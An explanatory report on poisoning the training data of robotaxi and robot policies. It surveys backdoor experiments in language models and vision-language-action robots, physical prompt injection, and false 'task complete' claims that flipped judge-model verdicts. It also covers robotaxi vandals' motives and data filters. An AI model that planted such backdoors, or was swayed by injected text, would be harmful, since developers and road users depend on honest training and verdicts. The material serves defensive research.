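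The team also had another model write eight false claims that each task was complete, and used the first that worked. These claims changed 37 of 73 correct verdicts by Qwen3.7 Flash, while irrelevant log lines changed seven. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhao and Yang did not train a robot on the false verdicts. Their attacker has to write to the robot's log, which a passer-by cannot do, and most of the robot judges Zhao and Yang cite receive no such text. The best defence is to withhold the log from judges that don't need it.

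A passer-by can put text in front of a robot's camera. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested written notes in a robot's workspace, some written as if by someone in authority. The attacks succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B, all older models. Three simple defences reduced these rates by 75% to 100%, although hiding text from the model could interfere with tasks that involve reading labels.

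These models planned the robot's next action, so the notes were evasion attacks whose effect would end when somebody removed them. If a note saying "task complete" fooled a success detector, the error could enter training and remain in the policy. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers fooled a learned success detector with a staged physical scene and then trained a robot on the result.

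A developer could require two different vision models to agree before recording a success. This would probably have stopped many of the false completion claims, which worked on Qwen but not on Gemini. It would have done little to prevent the wrong-drawer error, because a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, made the same mistake as Robometer. A cheap switch on the middle drawer would have caught that error.

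## How many poisoned examples are enough

If poison has to make up a fixed share of the training data, a fleet becomes safer as it grows. At a share of 1%, an attacker needs 100 clips in a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 clips in a dataset of a million. If a fixed number is enough, the extra clean clips give no protection. Most poisoning experiments on cars and robots cannot show which is true, because they add poison to a dataset of one size, so the number and the share rise together. In the billboard experiment, for example, each extra poisoned light raised both.

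### 250 documents in a small model or a large one

The best evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 of them from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The team trained larger models on more text, giving the largest over 20 times as much as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text.

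Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

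The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger phrase. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In another test, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. If *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples, this formula fitted the results:

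attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so extending this one to a fleet's millions of clips would be risky.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team varied the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. Producing gibberish or German is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

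Clean data gave more protection when it came after the poison. In one test, the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. A carmaker might therefore gradually remove a backdoor by continuing to train its old model on new clips, but retraining on its whole archive would expose the model to the poison again.

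### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately, in 161 training runs on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The backdoor made the model issue a hidden command to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Successful backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports the idea that the number matters more than the share, although the largest clean dataset was only four times the size of the smallest.

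The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% with 23 poisoned examples in the training of small add-on modules for language models. Since requirements range from about two dozen to a thousand, there is no good reason to expect 250 to be the right figure for a car.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, 36 of the backdoored models had trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. The backdoor was harder to hide with less clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned nothing from the poisoned examples alone. After the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German when the user's name was Michael and in English otherwise.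 The model presumably learned from the clean examples that the language depended on the name.

A more reassuring result comes from a model that processes images. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of backdoor failed completely when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned, though poisoning 1% could work. But the experiment changed only the proportion of poisoned examples, so their number and share fell together, and either could explain the failure.

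### Three bad episodes for a robot arm

Robot experiments are much smaller. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained smolVLA, a small open-source vision-language-action model, to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each, used 320 for training and kept 80 for testing.

To make a poisoned episode, they copied a clean one, put the word "!Imperio" in front of the written instruction, repeated the first camera image throughout, and replaced every action with one fixed arm position. They trained a shared model on the clean episodes, then trained three versions of it further with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added. They tested each version 30 times without the word and 90 times with it.

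| Poisoned episodes beside 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into a fixed position whenever the word appeared, even in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although in training the word always came first. With one poisoned episode, the arm did not learn the planted position and still moved much as it did in the demonstrations, but it became less reliable and usually failed to finish the task.

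Even without poisoning, the word reduced success from about 50% to 27.8% (25 of 90 trials), so only the further drop to 6.7% (6 of 90) can be attributed to the single poisoned episode. Part of that further drop could be chance variation between training runs, because each row of the table describes only one trained model. The policy also failed about half the time under normal conditions, and a more reliable one might be harder to break.

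Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one robot and one trigger word. Their attacker edits the instructions, images and actions directly in the dataset. The trigger was part of a typed instruction, so a passer-by who can only rearrange the scene could not have used it.

### Would a larger collection need 230 episodes or three?

The community collection on LeRobot, a platform where people share robot recordings, had 22,900 episodes. Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes to reach the same 1% share. If a constant number is enough, as in the language models, the attacker would need three, or 0.013% of the collection. Nobody has tested whether either number would be enough.

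The number of poisoned examples needed may depend on how long the developer trains. A model usually trains on each episode in a small dataset many times. If a developer used the same number of training steps for 22,900 episodes as for 323, each poisoned episode would be used about one seventieth as often, and three of them might be far too few. Souly and colleagues lengthened training as the dataset grew, so their models trained on each poisoned document as many times with a large dataset as with a small one.

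The community collection also covers many robots and tasks. Three poisoned episodes with a Lego brick might disable an arm that handles bricks but have no effect on one that folds towels.

### Making a robot do a different task

Making a robot carry out a task the attacker chooses is harder than making it freeze. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor called BackdoorVLA, whose trigger combines an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, simulated robots carried out the attacker's task in 58.4% of triggered trials, averaged over three VLAs. A real arm did so in 50%.

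Poisoning more of the data helped the attack most on difficult tasks. For the model OpenVLA, average attack success was 61% with 2% of the data poisoned, 75% with 4% and 76% with 10%. On the most varied set of tasks, it rose from 8% to 49% over the same range. Averaged over the three models, the trigger word alone worked in 67% of trials and the trigger object alone in 46%, which puts an attacker who can only place objects in front of a camera at a disadvantage. Longer training eventually weakened the backdoor, and Li and colleagues chose a training length that suited the attack, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

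*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a robot arm's starting position as the trigger. The team poisoned 10 of the 100 recordings for each of five real tasks, and the robots then failed in about 90% to 98% of triggered trials. In the poisoned recordings, every movement went in the opposite direction to the demonstrator's. When the team used random movements instead, the failure rate for smolVLA fell from about 90% to about 70%, so a few consistent examples can do more than the same number of erratic ones. The attacker changes the data but does not control the training. Somebody must later put the arm in the trigger position, and Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician could do this.

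The attack that used the smallest share of poisoned examples required the attacker to have the most control. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced five of 500 simulated demonstrations with poisoned ones. Across four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and four sets of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78% of triggered trials. They also trained a real robot arm on four tasks, using 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each. When a blue cup was in view, the arm put it on a plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials.

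This attacker had full access to the model and ran the training, in which clean and poisoned demonstrations updated separate sets of weights. The team used a program to optimise the trigger object's texture, size and position. With the unoptimised object, the attack's success rate in one simulated test fell from 86% to 20%, even though the attacker still controlled the training. Earlier attacks that mixed in 1% poisoned data often made the robot fail its task but rarely made it perform the attacker's. In one set of tests, an attack called GoBA made the robot fail 94% of the time but reached its target only 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues' result is therefore much stronger evidence of a risk from malicious model suppliers than from someone who contributes a few recordings.

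None of these robot experiments kept the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while increasing the clean data.

### Why a rare trigger escapes dilution

A simple model shows why honest data may fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose a car's policy gives "keep straight" a score of 5 on an ordinary road. In each poisoned clip, a car steers left beside a blue square, and training on that clip adds 0.1 to the square's weight in favour of steering left. After *k* clips, the square outweighs the road if

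0.1 × *k* > 5,

so 51 clips are enough. In this model, honest clips without the square leave its weight unchanged, however many there are.

Real networks use the same weights for many features, so honest clips can gradually erode a backdoor. More honest data may also make the policy more confident about keeping straight, which would raise the 5 and the number of clips needed. But ordinary training does little to correct a fault that never appears. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned language models through several later stages of training, after which the models almost never produced the planted output on ordinary prompts.

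Changing common behaviour is harder because genuine clips of the same situation move the weights in the opposite direction. With 1,000 takeovers at the junction instead of 100, the five false ones would shift the average steering by a tenth of a degree instead of one degree.

The general quality of a language model also depends on the share of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. The increase in perplexity roughly followed

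Δ = *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. They proved that *a* is normally 2 if the best weights change smoothly as poison is added. Ten times as much clean data would then reduce the damage from a fixed amount of poison about a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the actual reduction would differ, but dilution still helps.

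### The cost of 250 staged scenes

At five minutes per scene, staging 250 poisoned scenes on a street would take about 21 hours. Staging 10,000, which is 1% of a million clips, would take 833 hours, though an upload rule that favours rare scenes could make that figure much smaller.

An attacker using correctly labeled scenes would probably need more than 250 examples. In most of these experiments, the poisoned examples paired the trigger with an answer the model would not otherwise have given, so the model made a large error on each one and training changed it a lot. A good driving policy already predicts a left turn at a real left-hand bend, so each clip with a blue square there may add almost nothing to the link between the square and steering left. Nobody appears to have measured how many such clips it would take to poison a driving policy.

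The 250 documents also all contained different text, whereas 250 recordings of one square at one bend may mostly teach the policy about that bend. The attacker would need many locations, which adds travelling time.

Someone who controls their own device can supply wrong actions, so they are more like the attackers in the language-model experiments. A car owner limited to four uploaded clips a day would need about two months to supply 250. A robot operator could put an unusual object beside a carton and hold the arm still for three 15-second episodes, all in less than a minute. A system like AgiBot's would send all three episodes to training.

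Anthropic argues that getting any poisoned examples into the training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number they needed. If one in ten staged scenes reached training, an attacker would have to stage 2,500 scenes to get 250 poisoned clips into the data, which would take more than 200 hours of work.

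## What interference with robotaxis shows about motives

Someone would need a strong motive to stage scenes for more than 200 hours without seeing any result. The best evidence about who might have such a motive comes from people who openly interfere with robotaxis. Since 2023, they have set the cars on fire, put traffic cones on them, jumped out in front of them and ordered fifty of them to one street. None of the reasons they gave reporters involves changing what the cars learn.

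### Protest with traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) mentions dozens of cases over a few months. Neither company answered questions about why a cone disables its cars, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

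Fortune (2023) quotes a video in which the group complained that the cars "block buses, emergency vehicles, and everyday traffic". The group asked viewers to choose empty cars and added, "It's really fun and anyone can do it." TechSpot's *San Francisco protestors disabling autonomous vehicles* (2023) reported that the video had almost 5 million views on Twitter. The group timed its "Week of Cone" to coincide with a vote by California's regulator on whether to let both companies carry passengers around the clock. When the regulator postponed the vote from July to August, the group called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working". The regulator then approved the expansion three to one.

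One activist told the interviewer in Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones* that the group had itself copied the trick, after members noticed a cone on a driverless car during Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride. A reporter for Mission Local watched the group stop one Waymo and one Cruise within 45 minutes. For the activists, "every minute seemed to be its own reward", even though company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

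Cones reappeared in 2026 in Denver, where a man has repeatedly stopped his Toyota in front of Waymos, placed cones around them and thrown eggs. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks since it opened its service in September, and its investigator reported seven to the police, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Nobody has identified the man, but his car belongs to a fleet that drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft can lease. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, therefore speculates that he may resent driverless competition.

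In Santa Monica, Waymo charges cars through the night at two lots beside residents' flats, and the beeping and flashing lights kept people awake. Some residents responded by blocking the cars with cones, their own vehicles or their bodies, which they called "stacking". Waymo called the police six times, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*. The man who started the stacking told The Samohi, a school newspaper, "My goal was to do anything that could somehow cause Waymo to stop operating." He relied on the cars being "programmed pretty well to not run you over".

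Waymo argues in court that stacking caused much of the congestion and noise that residents complained about, while the city says there is no evidence that residents manufactured the problem. If Waymo were right, residents would have staged scenes that then counted as evidence in a judge's decision. This is the closest any of these cases comes to data poisoning, though no model was involved.

### Pranks and dares

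In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered Waymos at the same time. Nobody got in, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee. Walz announced the prank in October as the "first" Waymo DDOS, a reference to the attack in which many computers overload a website. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Everyone was giddy, and when another car showed up there were cheers." Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026).

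Others want to find out what the car will do. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped. He ran alongside it and tried again, and it stopped every time, holding up a Jeep behind it. He seems to have been testing the car's limits, though he gives no reason in the clip.

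### Damage and threats

On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo on Jackson Street. People covered it in graffiti, smashed its windows and threw a lit firework inside, as the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown* (2024) reports. A fire department officer quoted in Newsweek's *San Francisco driverless car set ablaze* attributed the fire to 10 to 15 people. Their motive is unclear, and the attack may have been little more than a celebration that got out of hand.

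People protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned at least five Waymos on 8 June 2025, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). Time (2025) describes slogans on the cars that opposed ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. These slogans suggest that Waymo was not the main target. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that the cars had simply been in the wrong place.

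Other attackers act alone. Prosecutors charged one man with four counts of vandalising Waymos in August 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports a similar arrest in Los Angeles in July 2026.

Some people use a robotaxi's caution against its passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched a Waymo's windows for about six minutes and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while somebody stood near it. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes stopped a Waymo and demanded that the passenger open the car.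 The passenger thought they were thieves, and the men gave up after about five minutes.

It is hard to say how common these incidents are. Waymo called harassment of its riders "extremely rare" in Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) and the January attack a "rare occurrence", but gave no count either time, and police forces do not seem to publish one. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the problem to grow as fleets go from 100 cars to 10,000, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*.

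### What poisoning would ask of the same people

People like these could make the effort that poisoning requires. If Walz's 50 participants had each staged five five-minute scenes, they would have produced 250 in less than half an hour. The man in Denver has repeated nearly the same scene about 30 times in under three months, and at that rate he would reach 250 in a little under two years. Safe Street Rebel showed that strangers will copy a trick that works.

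But the people who stopped robotaxis with cones, summoned fifty Waymos or broke windscreens all saw the result at once, as Tay's users did. Someone who poisons fleet learning doesn't get the reward of seeing an immediate result, and other people cannot tell which staged scenes are worth copying.

Poisoning also suits protesters badly. Safe Street Rebel wanted attention before a vote on a known date, but the date of a fleet's next training run isn't public. The group also presented itself as defending bus passengers and emergency crews, and it told people to leave occupied cars alone. A hidden fault that sends a car through a red light would endanger the people the group said it was protecting.

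A ruthless opponent who wanted robotaxis banned could gain a lot from a single bad crash. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. An evasion attack would be a quicker way to cause a crash, but a backdoor would look more like the company's own mistake.

The law may not deter a patient attacker much. In *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Stumpf reports that Denver's prosecutors told reporters they did not believe the egging was a crime, "because there was no damage". Officials are still looking for a legal way to stop it. Putting a harmless object on a pavement would be even harder to prosecute. The Denver police also have photographs, video and the car's registration, but still have not identified the person responsible.

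### Could blocked cars learn the wrong lesson?

People who block cars could also change a driving policy without meaning to, if recordings of the incidents are used in training. Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have said publicly whether it uses them this way. Waymo has commented on access to recordings, however. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger who sat in a Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals attacked it. Waymo refused to give him the video, saying his request lacked a proper legal justification.

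These scenes would hardly appear in a random sample of driving. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the Denver attacks amount to about one per 1.5 million miles driven by the whole fleet. An upload rule that selects clips of people obstructing the car would pick up these scenes much more often. The Denver clips would then make up a noticeable share of the fleet's training data on people carrying cones towards a stationary car. Driving off early would be a good response to this man, but it would be dangerous if the person were a road worker.

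In imitation learning, the effect of blocking a car depends on whose actions the policy copies. A blocked robotaxi has no driver, so its recording shows a car waiting, and training on that would teach the policy to wait more. Using a remote operator's decisions as labels would probably have a similar effect, since Waymo's staff also chose to wait in January. A privately owned car has a driver who may lose patience and edge forward, and a policy that copied enough such drivers would learn to do the same.

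Reinforcement learning could push in the same direction. Suppose training charges a car 1 point for each minute of delay and 1,000 points for touching a person. Waiting out a six-minute blockade costs 6 points. Creeping forward takes one minute but touches somebody with probability *p*, so its average cost is

1 + 1,000 × *p*,

which is less than 6 when *p* is below 0.5%. People who block a car on purpose are watching it and can usually step aside, so with them *p* may be that low. With a small child or someone who has fallen over, it would be far higher. A policy that had learned from pranksters might creep towards all of them unless it could tell them apart. However, a car that always stops for people never tries creeping, and its recordings would contain no evidence that creeping works.

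The man behind the pole might have the opposite effect. A trajectory predictor trained on his jumps would learn that people beside poles sometimes leap into the road, and the car would brake more often for people who are just standing there. Three or four jumps should make little difference among millions of ordinary pedestrians, unless the fleet uploads only clips with hard braking.

Any such drift would be hard to recognise from outside, because makers also change this behaviour on purpose. Waymo told The Wall Street Journal that it was trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive" (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026) lists a software recall of 4,488 Waymos over cars stopping after a hand gesture.

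Interference already changes fleet behavior more quickly than training would, because the people who run the fleets respond to it. After the Los Angeles fires, Waymo removed its cars' ability to drive into the downtown area, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025). The change took about a day and required no training.

### Who else might want to poison a fleet

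There is no known case involving any of the groups below, so what follows is inference from their interests and their access.

A competitor would benefit if a rival's cars drove badly. But its own cars use the same streets and might record the same props, and everyone who staged the scenes would have to keep the plan secret. A competitor also has cheaper, legal ways to damage a rival. Barmann reports that Uber wrote to the city of San Francisco and blamed Waymo after traffic there came to a standstill on 4 July 2026.

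Insiders have much less need to manipulate what vehicles encounter on the street, because they have direct access to the labels, the dataset or the training run. An engineer may also be able to test the new model before release to see whether the poisoning worked. A grudge or a bribe would be enough to motivate an insider.

A state could fund years of work and wait for the result. It might want a backdoor that stays hidden until a crisis, then stops thousands of cars at once or makes them crash. To plant one, it would probably recruit an insider or break into the company's systems, because staging scenes for the cars to learn from is so unreliable. The only advantage of staged scenes is that they leave no intrusion for investigators to trace, although the fleet's cameras would repeatedly record the people staging them.

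Residents who want less traffic are the most plausible group to poison fleet learning with staged scenes. They are on the same street every day, so they can easily repeat a scene, and they want a lasting change in how cars behave there. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put out cones with a sign asking human drivers to replace them after passing, so that they would keep blocking Waymos. The resident did this after complaints to the city and to engineers had apparently failed.

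Poisoning a model trained for a whole fleet is a poor way for residents to get a different route past one address, which Waymo can change in its maps. They can also go to court. On 27 July 2026, a judge barred Waymo from using the Santa Monica lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). An appeal court suspended the order on 14 August while it considered Waymo's request for a longer stay.

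## Filtering out poisoned data when every label is correct

A staged scene can do harm only if the developer trains on the recording. Developers can search a dataset for poisoned examples before training, and most of their filters look for examples that differ from others with the same label. These filters can catch a straight lane line labelled as a bend. They work much less well on a real left-hand bend with a blue square beside it, because the recording is genuine and the label is correct.

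### Distance from typical examples

These filters, like Tesla's trigger classifiers, use the numbers a network calculates at an inner layer, where similar scenes produce similar lists of numbers. The simplest filter averages the lists for each label and removes the examples whose lists are farthest from their label's average.

A refinement called Deep k-NN compares each example with its nearest neighbours and removes it if most of them have a different label. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), it detected over 99% of the poisoned images in two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. In these attacks, the attacker might alter the pixels of a correctly labelled ship until the network processes it much like a frog, so its nearest neighbours are frogs. Nobody has altered the blue-square clip, so its neighbours are other left-hand bends with the same label, and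 the filter keeps it.

The simplest filter, which deletes outliers, might remove the clip if the square made it unusual enough, but it would also remove many of the rare scenes that fleets collect on purpose. Waymo compiled *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult driving scenes, by searching logs from millions of miles for things like construction zones and furniture on the road. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) treats the search for rare driving examples as a form of outlier detection. A maker would do better to send outliers to a reviewer than to delete them.

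### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that looks for a group of examples that all differ from the rest in the same way. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, take the inner-layer list *h*ᵢ of every example and subtract the average list *h̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
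4. Give each example the score *τ*ᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and train again from scratch.

In their tests, each poisoned image had one altered pixel and a wrong label, such as a plane labeled "bird". The pixel was the only good evidence for the wrong label, so the network gave it a lot of weight and the poisoned images stood out. Adding 250 of these images to the training data made the network misclassify about 90% of new images that contained the pixel. After filtering and retraining, the error rate was within 1% of a clean network's.

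The filter is certain to work if the poisoned and clean examples are far enough apart on average:

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*.

Here *σ* limits how much each group varies in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. To guarantee that the filter works, the distance has to be about 11*σ* at a share of 5% and about 245*σ* at 0.01%. The filter can succeed at smaller distances, but a few poisoned clips in a huge dataset are harder to find.

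Correct labels can remove the gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the network processes them like images containing the trigger. The researchers mixed 100 of these with 800 clean images, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores. It caught none of the poisoned images for eight of the ten pairs of image classes, and caught 8 and 55 for the other two.

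A staged scene needs no such changes. In the earlier example of 60 uploaded tyre clips, ten of them staged, the filter would remove 15 clips, at least five of them genuine. If the staged tyres looked no different from the others, it would remove an average of 2.5 staged clips and 12.5 genuine ones.

The filter can fail against triggers that are real objects, even when the labels are wrong. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face recognition with triggers such as sunglasses and bandanas. The filter found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photos, and retraining without them reduced the attack's success by less than 2%.

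### Clustering a network's inner activations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It may recognize a real speed limit sign by the number on it, but classify a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker. The method groups the last hidden layer's activations by label, compresses them, and divides each group into two clusters.

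The division always produces two clusters, so the developer needs to check whether one of them is poison. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious, as is a clean gap between the two. The most thorough check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the examples left out. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, somebody probably relabelled them.

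This check would not flag the blue-square clips, because a model trained without them would still recognise the bends and steer left, as the labels require. The method assumes that the poisoned examples came from another class, but these clips did not.

Clustering also raises many false alarms. In the face recognition tests, it wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photos, because photos with sunglasses or bandanas activated many of the same neurons as photos without them. *ATAAT* (2026) adapted clustering to a VLA, where the method flagged 18.4% of harmless runs and still let 27.1% of attacks succeed. The paper attributes these errors to the natural variety of robot movements.

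### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can recognise a backdoor without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model then tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat on. Somebody could innocently collect the same pictures from people who dress up their cats, and the pictures would look no different. Likewise, a clip of a blue square looks the same whether an attacker or a shopkeeper put the square there.

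The team based its own filter on the assumption that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. They trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data, and measured how including each example changed the predictions for every other example. They then searched for the group of examples that most strengthened the predictions for one another and removed the 10% with the highest scores.

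The table shows how accurately the retrained networks classified images containing the trigger after two clean-label attacks. In the first, the attacker added the trigger to the poisoned images and distorted them to make their real content harder to learn. In the second, which is more like a staged scene, the attacker only added the trigger. The poisoning rates were 5% and 10%.

| Filter | Trigger and distortion | Trigger only |
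|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 51% | 57% |
| Spectral signatures | 86% | 72% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues' filter | 85% | 85% |

Spectral signatures did much better here than against Saha and colleagues' attack, so they can sometimes work even when every label is correct. Khaddaj and colleagues' filter did well in both tests and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points. But nobody can train a fleet policy 100,000 times, and the strongest feature in driving data may well be genuine, such as the brake lights of the car in front.

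### Estimating the influence of each example

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a model had trained without a particular example, so that nobody has to retrain it to find out. Take the ten takeovers from a rare situation, five straight ahead and five false ones at 20 degrees, which gave an average of 10 degrees. Without one false takeover the average would be 8.9 degrees, and without one honest takeover it would be 11.1. For a neural network, the influence of an example *z* on some measure of performance *J* is approximately

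*I*(*z*) = −∇*J* · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

The last term, ∇ℓ(*z*), describes how the training error on *z* changes with the model's weights. *H*⁻¹ converts this into how the final weights would shift if *z* counted slightly more in training, and ∇*J* converts that shift into a change in performance. A negative result means the example harms performance.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robot demonstrations. It runs the trained policy several times, scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each run. Demonstrations that contributed mainly to failures get a negative score, and the developer can remove them and retrain.

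One of their tests closely resembles clean-label poisoning. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Every demonstration was correct, but horizontal pulls appeared more often in front of a white background. In 25 trials with that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44%. After the team filtered the demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84%. A filter that rated the quality of the demonstrations barely helped, because it rated the horizontal pulls higher for varying less.

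This is the most promising of these filters for a staged scene, since it scores a recording by whether it helps or harms the policy's performance. However, the trials had a white background, so the policy's mistake caused failures that the method could trace. If no trial includes a blue square on a straight road, the method has no failure to trace back to the planted clips. The calculation also takes about as much computation as training the policy. And the method scores demonstrations one at a time, so when 250 clips teach the same false cue, removing any one of them may appear to make little difference.

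### Synthetic data can spread the poison

Developers often enlarge a dataset with artificial examples, a practice called augmentation. Some earlier studies suggested that this dilutes poison, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for 3D point clouds, the kind of data that lidar produces.

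Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 1,500 examples of each. To poison one class, they deleted a random half of the points from some of its objects and kept the correct labels. In a second version, they trained a generator on the partly poisoned class and gave the classifier the generator's output instead. They measured the attack's effect by the increase in the share of all test objects that the classifier missed.

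| Poisoning rate | Original data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half of the 600 test objects belonged to the poisoned class, so 17.6% overall means that the classifier's miss rate on that class rose by about 35 percentage points after the attack. The generator had apparently learned to produce damaged shapes.

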